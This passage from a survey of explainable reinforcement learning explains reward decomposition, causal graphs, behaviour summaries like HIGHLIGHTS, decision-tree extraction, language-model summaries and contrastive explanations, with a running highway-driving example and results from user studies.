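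Juozapaitis and colleagues found a case where the mismatch ruins the agent's behaviour. In a small grid world, the agent stands directly below a treasure worth 15, and taking it ends the game, but the agent walks into the wall on its right until time runs out. The separate values explain why. The treasure head gives similar values to every action, since the treasure will still be there after a bump into the wall. The gold head adds a bonus to every action that keeps the game going, because the agent could still collect gold. Walking into the wall therefore has a higher total value than taking the treasure, and the same happens at each step, so the agent collects neither treasure nor gold.

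Their remedy is to make all the heads assume the same next action, the one with the highest total:

a⁺ = the action a′ that maximizes Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

Each head then moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), so it learns how much of its own kind of reward the agent's actual policy will earn. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that every part converges to its correct value when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world, where the correct values could be computed exactly, the network's values came very close to them.

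The training rule therefore affects what the bars mean. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used van Seijen and colleagues' rule to train highway agents on the same three kinds of reward as in the example. They describe the bars as a faithful representation of how the agent decides, and in their experiments, which paired the bars with behaviour summaries, participants successfully used the bars to identify the agents' priorities. But with that rule, a bar of 8 for the right lane isn't a forecast of what the car will earn there.

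### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Three bars are easy to read, but some agents' rewards would need many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has over ten parts. For such cases they define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined.

The program first adds up the sizes of the chosen action's disadvantages to get a total, d. It then collects advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. When moving right is compared with accelerating, d is 4, all of it from speed. The right lane contributes an advantage of 5, which exceeds d, so the minimal sufficient explanation is the right lane alone.

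To show why all the listed advantages are needed, the program removes the smallest one, which leaves a sum v that is no longer enough, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. In the highway case, removing the only advantage leaves 0, and the speed disadvantage, at 4, exceeds it. The full explanation is "the right lane, despite the speed".

Nothing much has been saved there, since the only bar left out was zero. Suppose instead that the designers also rewarded saving fuel, driving smoothly and keeping a distance from the car ahead, and that the differences came out like this (the numbers are again invented):

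| Kind of reward | Moving right minus accelerating | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Right lane | +5 | Yes |
| Fuel | +2 | Yes |
| Smoothness | +1 | No |
| Speed | −6 | Yes |
| Distance | −0.5 | No |

The disadvantages add up to 6.5. The right lane contributes an advantage of only 5, but fuel adds 2, and the total of 7 outweighs the disadvantages. Without fuel, the disadvantage in speed alone would outweigh the remaining 5. The passenger can therefore ignore smoothness and distance.

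If the chosen action has no disadvantages, as when moving right is compared with slowing down, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty, although their formula, read literally, would still require one advantage. An empty explanation means that the agent expects the action to be at least as good as the alternative in every respect, and an interface would have to state this explicitly.

How much this shortens explanations depends on the task. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues counted the reasons needed in one artificial task, a grid with eight pieces of fruit, random lightning and nine kinds of reward. One reason was enough for the vast majority of pairs of actions. Without numbers, though, a short explanation leaves out the size of the margin. "The right lane outweighs the speed" is equally true when the margin is 1 and when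 it is 100, and a driver deciding whether to override the agent would want to know which.

Developers have already learned unexpected things about their agents from this method. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, rewarding it for landing safely and penalising it for crashing and using fuel. They also gave it shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide learning, for things like low speed and being close to the landing pad. The explanations consisted almost entirely of shaping rewards, even near the ground, where one would expect the danger of crashing to dominate. The real objective hardly influenced the agent's decisions. Developers could not have seen this from its behaviour alone, because it landed well.

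### When the agent expects the reward

A bar of 8 for the right lane could mean one large reward in ten seconds or small, steady rewards that start immediately. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) split the action value by when rewards arrive instead of by kind, which they call temporal reward decomposition. For each action, the network estimates the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus one total for all later steps. These estimates add up to the ordinary action value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

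In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points, and the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. Reward bars for "coins" and "treasure" would show that the routes offer different prizes, but not that the drone chose between them on timing.

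The network learns these numbers by comparing neighbouring moments. Its prediction for three steps ahead should match, after discounting, the prediction for two steps ahead that it makes one step later. Towers and colleagues trained new networks to imitate existing Atari agents while learning the longer output. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones, and training ran about 10% slower. The charts describe the new agents, whose action values were close but not identical to the originals'.

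In Space Invaders, the charts show that the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, with sharp peaks for the next two rewards and blurred ones further ahead. Rewards in that game count as either 0 or 1 for the agent, so the height of a peak is also the probability the agent gives to scoring at that step. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired, but after that the two forecasts were the same. A player who saw the agent hold its fire could conclude that the choice made little difference to the rewards it expected.

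*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two splits, so a chart can show each kind of reward at each future step. The method can also forecast events, such as the chance that the car will be in the right lane five steps from now, which may mean more to a passenger than a reward does. Because it learns forecasts even for actions the agent would not choose, it can compare the chosen action (the fact) with an alternative (the foil).

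They also work out how much value a chart of limited length can miss. If no single reward is larger than 1, the value beyond the first H steps is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, a chart of 40 steps misses at most 0.15 out of a possible 10. With 0.99, the factor Towers and colleagues used for their Atari agents, it could miss up to 67 out of a possible 100. When the discount factor is high, a chart may therefore leave out most of the reward the agent expects.

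Ordinary users have struggled with these charts. Participants in the goal-identification study mostly failed to recognise goals from a 40-step chart, and they rated it lowest of the four explanations for confidence, ease and understanding (2.9, 2.6 and 3.0 out of 5). Towers and colleagues suspect that reading the charts requires too much knowledge of what a reward is and how agents learn from it. A split by time alone also doesn't label the rewards, so a peak might represent a dot or a ghost. Labels would have helped, but in that study they would also have revealed the answer.

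### Causal graphs and "why not?"

A passenger who hears that the agent expects 5 more from the right lane may still wonder how changing lanes produces that gain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) answers such questions with a causal graph. Its agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and try to destroy each other's. The agent has four actions, and its situation is described by nine variables, such as how many supply depots and barracks it has.

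The researchers draw the graph by hand. Each arrow between two variables is labelled with the action through which the first affects the second. For example, the arrow from workers to supply depots is labelled with the action of building a depot. Further arrows lead through army size to the rewards, which the agent receives for destroying enemy units and buildings. During training, a regression program estimates the strength of each effect from the agent's experience.

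To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports only the start and end of the chain to keep the answer short. To answer the contrastive question "why not build barracks?", it estimates the counterfactual state in which barracks would have been the better choice and compares it with the actual state. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has one supply depot and the model puts the desirable number at three. The program answers that building a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

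To test whether the answers help, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. One group saw only video of the game. A second also got explanations from an older method, which names a variable the action is likely to increase. The third got the video with standard causal explanations, and the fourth got it with more detailed ones. After watching five clips and asking their own "why" and "why not" questions, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1.

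| Condition | Mean prediction score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

The standard causal explanations did significantly better than video alone (p = 0.006) and the older method (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from either, so the extra detail brought no measurable benefit. The scores are less impressive than they look, because answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8, only slightly less than people who had only the video scored.

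Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the older method's, but compared with video alone, only the advantage in sufficiency was significant. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly in either comparison, even though their predictions had improved.

Trust did not change significantly on any of the four scales (confident, predictable, reliable and safe). Madumal and colleagues had expected trust to rise as understanding improved. They suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If the agent is not trustworthy, the result is reassuring, because an explanation that made people trust it more would do harm.

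A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began with 240 explanations written by 30 participants who had watched StarCraft agents. Most mentioned a later action that depended on the current one, such as training marines so that the agent could attack. The paper therefore adds a prediction of the agent's future action to the causal explanation. In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, this version did better than two others. The highway equivalent would be "it moved right so that it could take the exit", which the passenger could not learn from a reward bar or a saliency map.

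### Learning the graph from play

Drawing a causal graph by hand is feasible for nine variables but gets harder as the number of variables grows. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses a program to find the arrows. Experts still choose the variables, which in the strategy game MicroRTS are the numbers of each type of unit on both sides. For every pair of variables, the program estimates how much one changes when the other does, with the rest held constant. It draws an arrow if the range containing 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or below zero.

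The global graph covers whole games and shows only which variables affect which. The program also produces a local graph for a single moment, which adds the direction and strength of each effect. In one local graph, more barracks lead to more long-range units, which reduce the enemy's heavy units. In the game that followed, a newly built long-range unit did destroy a heavy one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs with eight experienced strategy game players. Each predicted how games would continue, sometimes with a local graph and sometimes with feature attributions and a view of earlier moments. They were right 8 times out of 8 with the graph and 4 times out of 8 without it. They also rated both kinds of graph from 1 to 5.

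| Statement | Local graph | Global graph |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the agents | 4.63 | 4.50 |
| I was satisfied with the explanations | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Included enough information | 4.38 | 3.75 |

Players also responded well to the global graph, but least so on whether it held enough information. One player noted that it didn't show whether an arrow stood for an increase or a decrease, but accepted that this was because an effect can differ between situations. The same player had trouble with a local graph in which heavy and long-range units each reduced the number of the other, until the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off in production. Those two arrows disappeared from the global graph when Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter threshold of 99%, so they may not be reliable.

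With only eight people and sixteen predictions, these results are suggestive at best, as Zhang and colleagues say. The players rated the local graphs highly for trust, at 4.00 or above on every question, but they didn't answer the same questions about the agent without a graph, so the ratings can't show that the graphs increased trust.

### What the figures depend on

A bar representing one part of the reward helps only if the reader understands its label. A reward can be split in many ways, and a split that suits learning, such as one part for each place where fruit may appear, may not suit a user. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to read the code of an existing reward function, divide it into parts and name them. This saves designers work, but someone still has to check that a name like "stability" matches what the code rewards.

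A missing bar can mislead as well. Septon and colleagues penalized their highway agents for crashing but didn't give the penalty its own bar, so a passenger couldn't have told from the chart whether a lane change was meant to avoid a collision. A tall bar can mean that something is valuable or just that there is a lot of it. In Ms. Pacman, one of their agents prioritized ordinary pills, which bring the smallest reward each, because the maze is full of them.

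These methods also require more work from the developer than a saliency map does. Reward bars require an agent trained on separate rewards, or a copy retrained that way. A causal graph can be added to an agent that already works, but it may then describe the game more accurately than it describes the agent. Madumal and colleagues checked this by using their graph to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, so a fluent answer to "why?" would often explain an action the robot was not going to take. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs imitate the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

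Even a faithful bar shows only the agent's estimate. If the highway agent has missed a stalled car in the right lane, its chart will still show +5 for moving there, which gives the driver a reason to agree that seems sensible but is wrong. Sometimes the error is visible in the figures. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, and traced them to a fault in how the network was learning. More often the wrong figure looks plausible, and a developer has to compare it with the reward the agent went on to earn. For an action the agent didn't take, such as accelerating, the developer can make that comparison only by replaying the scene in a simulator.

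## Behaviour summaries: how the agent acts overall

A fleet manager choosing between two driving agents needs to know how each one drives overall. Watching them would help, but Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that much of a driving agent's behaviour is dull, such as sitting in traffic for an hour. Viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. A behaviour summary therefore shows only k short clips, where k is the number a person has the time and patience to watch.

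It is hard to choose which moments a summary should show. There are more than 800 quadrillion ways to pick five moments from a drive of 10,000 steps, so a program can't compare them all, and it isn't obvious what would make one set better than another. Some methods score each moment by how much depends on the agent's choice. Others look for the clips that could best help a viewer predict what the agent does elsewhere.

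### HIGHLIGHTS and its diverse variant

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, scores the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state scores highly if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward. When the highway agent chooses between moving right (10), accelerating (9) and slowing down (2), the score is 10 − 2 = 8. On an empty road, where every action leads to much the same result, it would be close to 0. The algorithm works as follows:

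1. Run the agent in a simulator and compute the importance of each state it reaches.
2. If the summary has fewer than k clips, add the current state. If it is full, find the clip with the lowest score and replace it if the current state scores higher.
3. Save the states just before and after the chosen one, so that viewers can see how the situation arose and what came of it.
4. Wait a fixed number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.
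5. Stop after a set number of simulations.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips. Each clip had 40 states, ten of which came after the important moment. The waiting period was 50 steps. Because the algorithm chooses clips while the simulation runs, it needs little memory, but it can miss a very important state that comes soon after one it has picked.

The most important states may also resemble each other, which would leave the manager with five clips of emergency braking and none of merging. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV changes the second step. It finds the clip whose important state is most similar to the current state and replaces that clip only if the current state scores higher. Suppose a full summary contains an emergency stop scoring 20 and a merge scoring 8, the lowest in the summary, and the agent now makes another emergency stop, scoring 15. The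 basic algorithm would replace the merge with the new stop, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two stops and keeps the first, so the merge stays in the summary. This requires a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features.

### What counts as important

Amir and Amir acknowledge a weakness in their score. When an agent has many possible actions, the worst may be one it would never consider, so the gap reveals little about the real decision. An alternative is to subtract the second-best value instead:

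I₂(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The highway agent's lane change now scores 10 − 9 = 1, so a moment that looked important under the first formula looks nearly trivial under the second. The first formula measures how much value the agent would lose by taking the worst action, and the second measures how much it would lose by taking the second-best. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses a third measure, the best value minus the average of all the values, which here is 10 − 7 = 3.

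Changing the list of actions affects the formulas differently. As two invented examples, suppose the designers add a second, equally good way to move right, or an option to stop in the lane, which has an action value of −50.

| Available actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| With a duplicate of moving right | 8 | 0 | 2.25 |
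| With stopping dead | 60 | 1 | 17.25 |

Redundant actions are a problem for the second formula. If the agent has two equally good ways of moving right, every state in which moving right is best scores 0, even if all the other actions would cause a crash. Duplicates don't affect the first formula, but one terrible action that is always available can make almost every state look important. Septon and colleagues note that researchers define importance differently across environments because the possible actions differ.

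All three formulas use the agent's own estimates, so a poor agent may miss situations that people would consider important. If the highway agent fails to detect a stalled car in the right lane, its action values will look like those for any other lane change, and the summary may leave out the moment the manager most needs to see.

### Telling a good agent from a bad one

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that played Ms. Pacman. They trained the agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, with the game score hidden, and chose one to play for them. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents.

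The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips from the start of play and random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest were easy to distinguish even with random clips.

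The opening clips especially misled participants who were comparing the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and participants mistook this for bad play. Watching an agent from the start for as long as time allows is therefore not a safe substitute for a summary.

In the second experiment, 48 participants compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Both algorithms beat random clips for all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved on basic HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high. Participants often explained this choice by saying that a ghost had caught the weaker agent or that the better one had eaten ghosts.

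They were right, but they relied on one or two events. If the better agent's summary had happened to show a ghost catching it, the same reasoning would have led them to the wrong answer. Amir and Amir recognise this danger and suggest that summaries should also convey how likely each situation is. Participants' confidence was also an unreliable guide. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

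HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, so a manager comparing two agents that act alike in important states can get similar summaries even if one agent is much better overall. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes this problem and proposes showing states in which the agents disagree, which makes the summary contrastive.

### Critical states and when to take over

A driver who supervises an agent has to decide when to intervene. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the score of the best action exceeds the average score of all actions by more than a chosen threshold. The highway agent's lane change is critical at a threshold of 2 but not at 5. Huang and colleagues propose showing people an agent's critical states before they use it. A driver might see that the car does the wrong thing in one of these states, or that it treats an empty pedestrian crossing as critical. The driver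 might also notice that none of the critical states include pedestrians crossing elsewhere, and be ready to brake for them.

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to such errors, using the video game Pong and 72 participants. They constructed sets of critical states with at most one error each. A wrong action clearly lowered trust compared with a correct set, but a missing or unnecessary critical state did not lower it significantly. People probably notice a missing situation less easily than a paddle moving the wrong way. Almost half of the participants who had seen only correct behaviour still took control unnecessarily in a similar state.

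The second study used a highway simulator and two driving policies, one with 10,000 rounds of training and one with 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 steps, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations. The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps, sorted them into ten groups of similar states to avoid showing near-duplicates, and showed some participants one state from each group. Other participants saw a minute of continuous driving or randomly chosen states.

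Sixty people then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Of the three groups, only the one that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant.

People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust, which it may be for the better policy. But if a policy fails in simple traffic, making drivers less willing to intervene could be dangerous, even if they trust it less than the better policy.

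### Choosing clips so that viewers can work out the rest

Importance scores ignore how viewers generalise from the clips. Reconstruction-based methods start from a computer model of the viewer, M, and look for the set of examples T from which that model would best reconstruct the agent's policy π*:

choose T to maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with k examples in T

Here π̂(T, M) is the policy the model would infer from the examples, and ρ measures how similar it is to the agent's actual policy, for instance by how often the two choose the same action in states outside the summary.

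*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) assumes that viewers work out what a car is trying to achieve and use this to predict its driving. Researchers call this kind of inference, from behaviour to rewards, inverse reinforcement learning. Some scenes reveal much more about a car's objectives than others. A cautious car and an aggressive one may merge into an empty lane in the same way, but if another car is there, the cautious one brakes and merges behind it while the aggressive one cuts in ahead.

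A perfect reasoner would need only one example from the researchers' highway simulator, since each set of rewards led to at least a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried models in which a viewer rejects a set of rewards only if it would have produced a clearly different path. They recruited 191 people, of whom 161 passed an attention check, and asked them to pick the car's path in new traffic from four options. Examples chosen using the best of these models were better than those chosen for a perfect reasoner, but not significantly better than a random sequence.

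Huang and colleagues traced much of the problem to strategies that the examples left out. People who had seen the car cut in ahead but never merge behind did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither, apparently because they concluded that the car always cut in. The number of examples made no difference. When the researchers made sure that every strategy appeared at least once, the best model's examples beat the random sequence, but only narrowly (p = 0.049).

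In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) questioned whether people infer an agent's rewards. Viewers might instead find the most similar state they have seen and expect the same action, which is closer to imitation learning. The researchers tested this with 147 people and two agents. One agent chose combinations of two HIV drugs based on six blood measurements, with the medical names disguised. The other moved across a grid in which each tile's reward depended on its colour. Each participant saw a summary made for one of these two styles of reasoning and then predicted nine actions.

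| Task | Summary for matching similar states | Summary for inferring rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching similar states and only one described inferring a goal, so it makes sense that the first summary worked better. In the grid, 27% described inferring rewards, 15% described matching, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who inferred rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who matched states, but these groups had only 20 and 11 members. Among those who inferred rewards, the type of summary made no difference.

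People thus extrapolate differently in different settings, and even within one setting they vary. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity may be one reason, since few people have intuitions about drug combinations. A passenger who knows how human drivers behave may well think about a car's goals, but someone supervising an unfamiliar industrial process may look for similar cases, so a summary designed for one of them could be unhelpful to the other.

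### Rules and decision trees

Rules spare the viewer this guesswork, because they specify what to expect in situations no clip shows. To get them from a neural network, a developer can record many states along with the network's actions, then fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. A very small tree for the highway agent might amount to three rules:

- If the right lane is free, move right.
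- If it isn't and the road ahead is clear, accelerate.
- Otherwise, slow down.

A manager can read the tree's rules in seconds, but they describe a copy of the agent. Suppose the tree chooses the same action as the network in 97% of the recorded states. The other 3% might be the moments when a lorry cuts in, and a manager relying on the rules would then expect the wrong action. More branches would improve the match, but a tree with 500 branches is hard to read. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, identify this trade-off between accuracy and readability as the main limit of such methods. The match can also be worse on roads that the recording didn't cover.

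Another option is to use the rules in training. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava et al., 2026) alternates between writing rules with the help of language models and training the agent on a new policy guided by those rules. The method works even when the rules can't describe the whole policy, so a reader can't assume they are complete. In three studies, the rules significantly improved people's own performance at the tasks. As with the saliency maps for chess, this doesn't show that people understood the agent any better.

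### Summaries in ordinary language

A language model can also describe the agent's habits in prose. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues describe their system for doing this, SySLLM, most fully in *From Actions to Words* (2026). A captioning program turns each observation and action into text, such as a note that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left. The language model (GPT-4 Turbo) then reads the log of 50 games and describes the patterns. If the log is too long, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries.

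The model's wording varies, so it writes several versions of the summary. The system represents the meaning of each version as a list of numbers and averages these lists. It then chooses the version whose distance from the average is in the middle of the range, because versions very close to the average tend to be too general and those far from it tend to dwell on details.

To check SySLLM's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who had trained agents to watch two minutes of play and write their own. SySLLM covered about 84% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half, and the students accepted about 84% of SySLLM's points. For example, they all rejected its claim that an agent often checked for walls around it. A reader who hadn't watched the agent would have had no reason to doubt that claim.

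The researchers then compared SySLLM's text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One was efficient, one could see only a small area, and one acted at random. When asked which summary was better, 75.5% of participants chose the text. Participants were also given a summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short videos. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and there was no significant difference between the two. For the agent with the limited view, the text made people more confident but not significantly more accurate.

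Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, and one mentioned its explanation of why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model was given only a log of observations, actions and rewards, not the neural network, so any reason it gave was a guess based on behaviour. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) turns such explanations into explicit rules so that a program can test whether they describe the behaviour correctly, but a rule that predicts every turn could still come with the wrong reason.

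### What a summary leaves out

Clips leave out reasons too, although they can help people infer them. A clip that continues for a few seconds after a lane change might show whether the highway agent was avoiding the car ahead or overtaking it. Other reasons are harder to infer. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) trained an agent to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump onto logs to cross a river. They penalised dying in the river so heavily that the agent wouldn't jump. Participants who watched clips of this agent thought it needed practice everywhere, although its main difficulty was getting onto the logs.

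HIGHLIGHTS can also miss rare failures. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 games, 50 simulated games have only about a 5% chance of including it. Even if the mistake does occur, the algorithm will keep the clip only if the moment is important according to the agent's own values. Saulières describes methods that build summaries for situations unlike those in training, or that help find an agent's weaknesses. These methods are a better choice than HIGHLIGHTS for a developer who wants to find faults before release.

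Summarising each agent separately can hide how several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely joint behaviour. In a 20-person study, participants answered questions about coordination better when the summary showed the team's tasks together.

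The best evidence on whether dramatic clips distort people's view of ordinary performance also comes from Sequeira and Gervasio. They compared the agent that avoided the river, a well-tuned agent, and an agent that saw cars from too far away and was overcautious on the road. Participants watched clips chosen by 11 rules, then rated how far each agent could get in the game and how much help it needed. The researchers analysed answers from 77 people. In the table, 0 means participants' view of the agents' relative ability matched the agents' actual performance, and 1 means it was as different as possible.

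| Clips shown | Progress in the game | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Difficult moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from difficult to favourable | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of difficult moments made people underrate the best agent and think that all three failed about equally. Clips of favourable moments did fairly well on these two questions but misled people about where two of the agents spent most of their time. Clips of ordinary behaviour alone gave people a good idea of the agents' progress but a poor idea of how much help the agents needed. An even mix of common and rare situations worked well on both questions, while showing one clip of every type seems to have confused people. Participants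 were about equally confident under every selection rule, so they couldn't tell when a selection was misleading.

A one-sided selection can therefore mislead people about an agent's typical performance. It is less certain that HIGHLIGHTS does this, because Sequeira and Gervasio didn't test it, and it can select states the agent handles well or badly. Amir and Amir asked participants only to choose the better of two agents, which people can do correctly while overrating both. These studies also used games and simulators, and *BXRL* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether explanations of behaviour improve people's decisions when safety is at stake.

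Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding overall performance figures and a short description of what each clip is meant to show. A fleet manager who watched five near-collisions would then also know how many thousands of kilometres of uneventful driving lay between them.

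## Contrasts between actions and between policies

A behaviour summary shows what an agent did, but viewers have to guess what else it might have done. A contrastive explanation compares the agent's action, or its whole policy, with an alternative. Philosophers and psychologists have argued that people usually want such comparisons, and that comparing should make explanations shorter. Experiments with agents have had mixed results.

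### Why questions imply a "rather than"

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton considers a famine in India. A farmer may explain it by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why India had one when other countries did not.

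According to Lipton, a contrastive explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil. In another of his examples, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this, but only if Oxford didn't invite him too. Lewis also wanted to be near good friends, but he had friends in both places, so this doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Similarly, every action in the highway table earns 1 for lane changes, which contributes to the value of 10 for moving right but doesn't explain why the agent moved right rather than accelerating.

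Lipton argued in 1990 that contrastive explanations should be shorter because they can leave out whatever the fact and the foil share. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with an imaginary program that recognises insects and spiders in pictures. A complete explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would have to cover the legs, eyes, wings and lack of a sting. To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", the program need only mention that the animal has six legs.

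This works only if the explainer knows the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for a person who expected her to leave it closed, but not for one who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do that too. Reading every question as "why this rather than not this?" doesn't solve the problem because, as Lipton showed, a full answer would again have to include all the causes. He also thought that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, since otherwise there are too many differences to choose from.

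The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* discusses, argue that not all why-questions contain a contrast. In their view, people who ask out of curiosity may want a full causal explanation, while people who ask because something surprised them want a contrastive one. They also distinguish contrasts by what changes. A passenger might ask why the car moved to the right rather than accelerating, why it moved to the right when another car stayed in its lane, or why it moved to the right when it did and not a minute earlier.

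Lipton also left open what to say when several differences support opposite choices, as the right lane and speed do for the highway agent. The minimal sufficient explanations used with reward decomposition are one answer.

### Simulating the user's alternative

Lipton remarks that the ideal way to find out what made a difference to an event would be to compare it with the same event in a world where it turned out differently. This is impossible for an event like a famine, but a developer with a simulator can come close by returning to the moment of the agent's decision and making it choose something else.

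The method of van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, starts from an alternative that the user describes. Their agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program turns this suggestion into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

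Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the agent's own action value, and Q_I is a bonus for the suggested actions, large enough for them to win. The program learns the bonus from extra rewards, which it reduces as the agent gets further from the state the user asked about. At a distance d, it multiplies them by

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

At a distance of σ, 37% of the extra reward remains, and at 2σ only about 2%. The simulated agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its own policy. Forcing it to obey would be easier, but van der Waa and colleagues wanted the simulation to reflect how the agent would behave if it leaned towards the user's plan.

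The program then simulates both policies and translates the results into terms a user can understand, such as "next to a wall" or "in a trap". To build a contrastive explanation, it removes the consequences that both routes share. The shorter version lists only the consequences unique to the agent's route, which can leave out the main reason. If the user's route leads into a trap, the trap appears only in the longer version, which lists the consequences unique to each route.

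Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. Participants then said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations of the agent's strategy over explanations of single actions, and ample information over little. The preference for ample information counts against the idea that contrasts are good because they are brief. But the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial, as van der Waa and colleagues point out. The contrastive examples also used the agent's second-best action or policy as the foil, so the study did not test how people respond to explanations that address an alternative they suggested themselves.

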